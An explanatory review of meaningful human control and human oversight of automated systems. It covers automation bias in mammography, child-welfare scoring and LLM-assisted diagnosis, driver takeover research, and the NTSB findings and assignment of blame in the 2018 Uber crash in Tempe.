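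Calvert and colleagues applied the tracking condition to three real crashes, two involving Teslas and one an Uber test car. They found that tracking had failed in all three because none of the cars braked or swerved adequately. By this reasoning almost any serious crash is a tracking failure, so the condition adds little to what an investigator already knows from the crash itself. It is more useful before a crash, when designers can use it to identify situations in which the car would stop responding. They can then improve the software or keep the car out of those situations, for example by giving automated vehicles their own lanes.

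### Grading control

Control comes in degrees, and *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to grade it. An assessor scores four aspects of the tracing condition on a six-point scale: operational control of the vehicle, human involvement, people's ability to understand and use the system, and their understanding of their own moral responsibility. For each aspect, the assessor takes the highest score achieved by anyone, whether driver or designer. The lowest of those four scores is the final grade, because good steering can't make up for a lack of understanding. A car that either a human or the automation could drive scored 5 and 4 on the first two aspects but 2 on each of the others, so its grade was 2 out of 5.

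This makes the weak point easy to find, but the arithmetic has a flaw. Suppose the nurse's car again scores 5 for control and 4 for involvement, while the engineer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, and the nurse scores 1 and 5. The assessor keeps the two 5s and gives the car a grade of 4, even though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this split a responsibility gap. An assessor could avoid this by taking the lower of each person's scores for understanding and responsibility, then using the higher of the two results, which would reduce the grade to 1.

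A grade also goes out of date as software changes and drivers grow complacent. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a workshop where 11 invited experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government discussed this problem. They thought that control at Levels 2 and 3 was often not meaningful, and that a single driving test could not prepare people to supervise cars that change. They proposed assessing drivers continually, perhaps through regular check-ins that reflect new software, and giving them more training in simulators. Vehicles would need safety certificates, which authorities would update whenever new software affected how the car behaves. The experts also wanted manufacturers, regulators and researchers to learn from one another in groups for particular uses, such as trucking.

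Updating the certificate would be much easier than reassessing millions of private drivers, since a manufacturer has to prepare and send out each update anyway. The experts did not rank their proposals or test any of them. Reassessment might have caught the nurse's misunderstanding, but she could also have passed a check-in and gone back to her messages the next day.

### Is "meaningful" precise enough?

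The workshop experts complained that policies on meaningful human control are vague and that regulators interpret them differently. The theory itself leaves a lot open, including whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to resolve an ambiguity that remained four years after the theory appeared. In the Delft doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana defends the proposition that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

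George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure meaningful human control in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They put 24 people, aged 23 to 36, in a simulator of an automated car overtaking traffic on a rural road. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision using only the steering wheel. In some trials, the driver and the automation steered at the same time; the driver felt the automation's force on the wheel, and the automation sensed the driver's. In others, the automation gave way when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. Afterwards, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how far they had felt in control, felt responsible, and felt that the car had understood their intentions.

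The more the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt understood. This could be useful to carmakers, because a car can record steering forces but not feelings. George and colleagues rightly call their evidence preliminary, since their group of participants was small and rather uniform. A feeling of control can also be mistaken, and a larger sample wouldn't solve that problem. The nurse, for example, would have given her car excellent ratings until the evening of the crash.

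A regulator could not fairly fine a manufacturer for failing to "track human reasons", but it could enforce narrower rules that serve the same purpose, such as requiring the manufacturer to show that ordinary owners can say what the car fails to detect, or to name the person who accepted each known weakness. Lawmakers would first have to settle the disputed questions, including what to do when the driver's reasons conflict with a cyclist's. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) moves toward such rules. It proposes that designers define the situations in which a system morally ought to operate, as well as those it can technically handle. It also calls for people and AI to have compatible pictures of the situation, and for clear links between what the AI does and people who know they are responsible for it.

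### Does tracing bring back the scapegoat?

A company could easily satisfy the tracing condition as written by appointing a safety manager, explaining every weakness of the car to her, and having her sign a statement accepting responsibility, while giving her no power to delay the launch. She would understand the system and know that people would blame her. But she would only have replaced the driver as the person who takes the blame, and there would be more evidence to use against her.

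Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reject this arrangement. They say that tracing is "much more" than finding someone to blame, because it is meant to ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm. Their formal definition, however, mentions only understanding. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues fill this gap by requiring that a person's responsibility be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. By that test, the manager can't be held responsible for a launch she had no power to stop, and investigators have to look for whoever could have stopped it. The tracing condition also asks for "at least one" person, so finding her is no reason to stop looking for others.

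### The MABA-MABA trap

The second position starts from what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", a policymaker's mistake of assuming that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. They find this mistake throughout the law. The name comes from lists engineers used to draw up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which credit machines with speed and consistency and people with handling the unexpected. Crootof and colleagues argue that the combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, as well as new ones.

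Unidentifiable debris on a motorway is a typical case. Software may handle it badly. Drivers are good at improvising, but not in a fraction of a second, so giving them control helps only if they get it early enough to respond. American regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact.

The new weaknesses often appear where the human and the machine exchange information. In 1979 an instrument at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the reactor core. The operators took steps that uncovered the core, which then partly melted. Trusting a machine too little can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. The captain of the American destroyer John S. McCain often ran its new navigation system in a backup manual mode because he had so much trouble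 with it. That mode switched off safeguards that might have prevented the ship's collision in 2017.

### Lessons from railways, reactors and medical devices

Crootof and colleagues identify the roles a human in the loop can play. They think regulators should choose among these roles, then regulate the human and the automated system together. American agencies already do this in three fields, in varying detail.

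The railway rules are the most specific. Designers of systems that stop a train automatically must allow for the driver's limited memory and capacity to process information. They must keep the driver involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the driver must act, and explain what the automation is doing and why. The rules also limit displays to seven colours and require urgent information to appear in the centre of the driver's view. Companies must record their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can compare them with actual performance in service.

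After Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators began requiring control rooms that reflect "state-of-the-art human factor principles", leaving the details to guidelines that now run to 563 pages. The rules for medical devices are looser, because a device might be used in a quiet clinic or a moving ambulance. Manufacturers of certain devices must show through testing that the intended users can operate them effectively, and official guidance suggests how to do this testing without prescribing a layout.

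Crootof and colleagues draw lessons from these cases about design, human limits and organisation. Designers should give people the information they need and a real way to act on it, and should make the machine fail safely when there is no time for a handover. People need training that leads them to trust the machine neither too much nor too little. Boeing, for example, did not require simulator training for the automatic control system on its 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

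Organisations must avoid giving people conflicting goals. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that the score doesn't replace a diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. The doctor is in the loop but has a strong incentive to follow the score.

### Standards for a working pair

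These examples show that regulators can write standards for people and machines together. They are weaker evidence that the standards work, since Crootof and colleagues call them successful without comparing accidents before and after. Aviation offers some indirect support. Calvert and colleagues report that unmanned aircraft have had roughly 100 times the accident rate of piloted ones, and mainly blame badly designed controls and displays. The regular aviation industry, by contrast, introduced automation gradually and with its users' help. (Unmanned aircraft differ in other ways too, so design may not explain the whole gap.)

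Train drivers and reactor operators are also trained employees, whom a company can schedule, supervise and retrain. Car owners are not, so the medical device rules are probably the better model. A road safety regulator could require manufacturers to test their cars with ordinary buyers who have used them for months, because inattention like the nurse's would most likely not appear on the first day.

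Setting standards is harder for harms like unfair lending than for crashes. A regulator can count derailments, but people disagree about what makes a loan decision fair. Crootof and colleagues concede that checking whether a human is protecting someone's rights may be nearly impossible. They also accept that detailed rules are expensive and that audits or a right to contest decisions will sometimes do more good than a well-supported human in the loop.

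Another question is who answers for the pair. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for dividing duties between the provider and the user so that nobody was responsible for the whole. The final Act gives deployers more duties but still divides the work between two organisations. The railway rule on written assumptions might partly remedy this. If it applied to cars, the maker of the nurse's car would have had to record before the launch that it expected drivers to notice a stationary lorry in time, even after six months without an incident. Someone at the company would have had to sign that statement, and a regulator could have asked for the evidence supporting it.

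## Whether people can supervise automated systems reliably

If a carmaker had to sign a statement that drivers would notice a stationary lorry in time, it would need evidence that they do. Researchers have tested how people supervise machines in hospitals, offices and driving simulators. The results are discouraging on the whole, but they vary widely with how good the machine is and what the supervisor can see besides its output.

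### Why it is hard to watch a machine

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that people make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a loan officer makes the first kind of error by approving a forged application because the software raised no alarm, and the second by refusing a good applicant because of a faulty score.

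People who have seen software make mistakes can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore the software even when it is more accurate than they are. Training that only makes supervisors more suspicious could therefore lead to worse decisions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the people monitoring a system become less vigilant over time if it rarely makes an obvious mistake. Improving the software can therefore make it harder to supervise.

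The same paper quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which had already described the problem. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, often the hardest part of the job. They also install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. The operator can't follow its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, so the person who has to step in during an emergency may not have done the work for months.

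Some recent evidence suggests that doctors can lose skill after they start using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study only compared these two periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

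Some supervisors have doubts about a decision but can't act on them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories to decide how much help they got. The EDPS reports that advisers could officially override the software, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Time pressure also worsens automation bias, because looking for contrary evidence takes time. Employers can correct these problems more easily than they can change how human attention works.

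### Wrong advice about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
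|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to real clinics. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The study also compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so it does not measure how many mistakes the radiologists would have made without any suggestion.

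*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how readers performed with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read them again with it six weeks later. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, a large increase in errors of omission. But when the AI marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% without AI.

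Readers could inspect and dismiss a spot the AI had marked, but when it missed a cancer, they had no mark to direct them to it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), the researchers suggest that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

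Automation bias does not necessarily make the whole process worse. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and required 44% less reading work. No more cancers surfaced between screening rounds than with the usual reading. A hospital would have good reason to adopt such a system, but it would then have a weak case for blaming a radiologist who missed a cancer that the AI had not marked.

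### Call workers who noticed faulty scores

Some of the best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from Allegheny County, where officials stressed that supervisors had "full discretion" over child welfare investigations. The county's software gives each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. After its launch in 2016, a technical fault fed wrong data into the model, so call workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what the workers did in this situation, which would have been unethical to create as an experiment.

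Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when a fault had made the score too low, and only about 30% of the others. If they had followed the software blindly, the two rates would have been similar. Their decisions seem to have been right. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

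The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The software labelled some high-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and call workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all the cases with this label, and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. The difference is fairly small, but some families in the second group may have needed a visit for reasons the model didn't consider. The study also counts a score as faulty if it differs from what the model would have given with the right data, so a faulty score may not have misjudged the child's risk.

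De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers had heard the call and could look up the correct information in the original records, and that they had learned the job before the software arrived. It is unclear whether new staff who have always had a score would do as well, and the case of the Polish endoscopists gives some reason for doubt.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

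A single county or hospital might be unusual, so it helps to look at many experiments together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which expresses them in standard deviations so that results from different tasks are comparable.

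Overall, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one experiment, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, which is a problem for laws that rely on explanations to make oversight work.

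The software in these experiments is now outdated, but the pattern matters more as AI improves, because human supervisors outperform the AI on fewer tasks. The pattern also supports Huq's objection that a human reviewer can increase the total number of errors.

When software is rarely wrong, a reviewer who leaves 99% of its correct decisions alone can still add more errors than they remove. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects half of the errors, and wrongly overrides 1% of the 99,900 correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 50 errors but introduces 999, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 1,049.

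With the same reviewer, checking every decision reduces errors only if the software gets more than about 2% of them wrong. Michigan's MIDAS was far above that rate, with 93% of its accusations wrong.

Counting errors in this way assumes they are equally bad. If leaving a wrong decision in place does more than 20 times as much harm as overriding a correct one, the reviewer in the illustration is still worth having. This could well be true if the software cuts off people's benefits and the reviewer's mistakes only let some ineligible people keep theirs. An agency that wants to rely on this argument should say so and estimate both rates.

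### Can reviewers stop discrimination?

Lawmakers often hope that human oversight will catch discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or loan, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed or how much they had repaid.

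One group of professionals decided without AI recommendations. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that disregarded gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

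The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias about nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their decisions still reflected the prejudice in its advice. This can happen because advice that changes only a few decisions still shifts the overall result if it always pushes them in the same direction.

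The experiment described each applicant by little more than six characteristics, and the payments were a few euros, so real recruiters might behave differently. In follow-up interviews, however, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were not inclined to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's own summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases.

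### Supervising newer AI

Language models raise the same difficulty, because their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations, and these physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped the physicians a little, but it clearly didn't protect them fully.

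Warnings about specific cases may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a second automated check, which marked each recommendation green, amber or red based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9.

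Some results are better than the older experiments would suggest. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who never responded. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI on every legal requirement. With its help, they followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. On most requirements, they matched or exceeded the AI's own performance. It probably helps that a reviewer can check a legal requirement against a document.

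Software agents that carry out long tasks are harder to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and looked at the results, but these checks did not turn up the evidence they needed to spot a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defects as on tasks where people tended to find them. A manager who judged the oversight only by their activity or confidence would have concluded that it was working. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

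### Taking back control of a car

A driver has much less time to respond to an automated system than a loan officer or a radiologist. Researchers usually study drivers' responses using takeover requests, in which a car with Level 3 automation signals the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of these studies, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input.

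A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 150 metres during a five-second takeover. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the takeover request came seven seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead. At 110 kilometres an hour, a driver who needed five of those seconds to take over would have about 60 metres left to brake or steer. The driver would have more room if the car slowed down while waiting.

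Speed is only part of a good takeover. The driver has to notice the request, look at the road, work out what is happening, choose what to do, and steady the car. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that fast responses can come with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. A regulator that set only a maximum takeover time might reward drivers for grabbing the wheel before they understood the situation.

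*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites research in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not always take over from the automated system sooner or more safely. Mental load seems to affect the quality of the takeover more than awareness does.

Drivers probably handle takeover requests better in simulator experiments than they would on the road. In the experiment with the seven-second warning, participants did a memory task while the car drove, but each request came within a minute of the automation starting, and they had instructions to drop the task at once. They also went through this nine times, whereas someone on a real motorway may go months without a request and then get one while half asleep.

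At Level 2, the driver may get no request to take over. The nurse whose car failed to recognise a broken-down lorry had to notice for herself that the car wasn't braking. She was like a radiologist reading a mammogram on which the AI has marked nothing, but she had only a few seconds and lacked a radiologist's training in looking for what was missing. Paying someone to monitor the car doesn't solve the problem either, since the test driver in the Tempe crash was reportedly watching a television show.

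Camera-based driver monitoring can help with part of this. A camera that follows the driver's head and eyes can detect when the driver is reading a phone, which a sensor that only detects hands on the steering wheel can't do. The car can then sound an alarm, slow down or switch off the assistance for the rest of the journey. Such a system might have stopped the nurse from answering messages on her commute if the alarm came quickly and she couldn't easily defeat it.

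A driver-monitoring camera can measure where someone is looking but not whether they have understood what they see. Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of people reading mammograms. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' gaze settled on the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI, yet they detected far fewer of the cancers. Reading a mammogram is very different from watching a road, but a driver can presumably also stare straight ahead and expect the car to brake. Manufacturers should therefore not assume that a driver who passes the camera's test is ready to take over.

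### What makes oversight work

Oversight has worked best where the supervisor had independent information. Allegheny's call workers could consult the original records, and the court reviewers had the filings. A loan officer who sees a score of 41 and no reasons is in a much worse position, even with an hour for each file, because more time helps only if the officer has something useful to do with it.

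The EDPS recommends that organisations give supervisors enough time, stable working conditions and the freedom to override a system without fearing for their jobs. Training should include examples of the system's failures, since seeing them directly can reduce automation bias. When a decision is not urgent, supervisors can record their own judgment before they see the system's. A bank, for example, could hide the credit score until the loan officer has entered a provisional decision, though the software would then save less time.

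For critical decisions, a second person can check the first, or both can decide without knowing what the other chose. Separate decisions protect better against shared mistakes, because a reviewer who sees the first person's approval may defer to it. Explaining the machine's output is a less certain remedy. The EDPS favours explanations, but also cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which simple explanations accompanying wrong recommendations led to worse choices of antidepressant.

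One of the most useful ideas comes from baggage screening. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays at unpredictable moments and tells the screener immediately whether they caught or missed one. This keeps people alert and gives them the feedback that most supervisors never get. It also measures how many errors they catch. Auditors found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool was right. Planting some known errors among test cases would help to settle the matter. (Planting them in real cases would be dangerous unless someone could reliably remove them before they had any effect.)

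Referring only some cases to a person can reduce the number of wrong decisions. In the earlier illustration, suppose the 2,000 decisions with the lowest confidence scores contained 80 of the software's 100 errors. If the same reviewer checked only those decisions, they would catch 40 errors and add about 19, leaving about 79 wrong decisions instead of 100. The benefit depends on reasonably accurate confidence scores, and the EDPS warns that systems often can't assess their own limits.

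What the reviewer sees also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 questions it got wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

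Organisations can also check a sample of decisions afterwards. This takes much less work than reviewing every decision, and may reveal a pattern, such as how the system treats seasonal workers' winter gaps. But by then the bank has already refused the loans, and people outside the sample get no individual review.

The EDPS describes its paper as practical, not as a legal interpretation. The evidence behind its recommendations is uneven, and an organisation can't know whether a measure works for its own staff and software until it tries it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argued that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard the algorithm's poor recommendations, even when they were given an explanation of how it worked.

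### What a fair regime can expect of a supervisor

It is fair to expect a supervisor to make an effort. The loan officer should open the file, use the time available, give an honest reason for the decision and report any fault they notice. A Level 2 driver should watch the road and leave the phone alone. Most people can do these things most of the time, and excusing every lapse would remove a reason to take care.

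The standard for a supervisor's success should depend on how ordinary people perform with the same equipment under the same conditions. If experienced readers miss most of the cancers that an AI has failed to mark, missing one is poor evidence of carelessness. The same applies to a Level 3 driver who responds to a takeover request as quickly as most people do but still crashes. How early the car warns the driver should not be based on the average takeover time, because many licensed drivers take longer.

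The organisation that relies on the supervisor should have to produce this evidence. It can run the tests, count the overrides and change the workload, which a loan officer or a car owner can't do. If it has never measured how many errors its supervisors catch, it shouldn't be able to defend a bad outcome by saying that it had assigned someone to supervise.

The nurse's case is harder because both she and the manufacturer failed. She could have left her messages alone, and the manufacturer could have predicted that she would come to trust the car. She might have hit the lorry even if she had been looking up, so an investigator would also need to know how often attentive drivers in that car stop in time.

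## Who is blamed when a supervised vehicle crashes

People often blame someone for a crash long before investigators know whether an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone buckles to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation for working properly. This can happen without anyone planning it, because of how engineers and regulators divide work between people and machines and how reporters describe accidents.

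Elish derived the idea partly from the Three Mile Island accident, in which misleading instruments contributed to the operators' mistakes. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves to save money. About two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error". A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

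The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers no longer prevented manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the plane's angle became extreme, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had known about the icing and begun replacing the sensors. Elish partly blames certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure.

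The Therac-25 is Elish's counterexample. Its operators had almost no way of knowing they were giving overdoses, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. A few famous cases can't show how common these zones are. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of fault, not legal liability.

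### The crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder test of the idea, because the operator seems to have been doing something her employer had forbidden. On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system hit and killed her. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

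The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
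| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
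| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and starts a gentle slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

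The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second pause in which the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres an hour.

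The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it may overstate the system's performance, though a British track test of the same model also found that it would stop or slow down considerably.

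The operator was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel, but a camera showed that for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show.

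The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent, and it attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

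Only the operator faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury considered the company's conduct.

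### What the operator should have done

An inquiry that starts with the operator can quickly build a fairly strong case against her. Uber had given her at least three weeks of training and banned phones at the wheel, and she had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. When police recreated the scene at night, an officer driving slowly towards it could see a pedestrian from 194 metres away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

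This makes her a poor example of someone taking the blame for a machine she couldn't control. Elish wrote before the final investigation report, when it was less clear whether the operator had been looking at her phone or at the car's screen. But the calculation assumes an attentive driver, and the NTSB also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The experiments on supervision found that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. She was responsible for streaming a show, but Uber should have expected some of its operators to stop paying attention.

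### What the company and the state should have done

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she picked up a phone.

Uber could also have noticed through the camera facing the operator in each car. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. She had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier. Uber knew that phones were a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. But it had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having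 no experience in safety management.

The one-second pause, the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking and the introduction of the tablet each removed a layer of protection, which made safety depend more on whether one person was watching the road. The pause was a reasonable response to false alarms, there were technical grounds for switching off the braking, and the tablet made logging easier.

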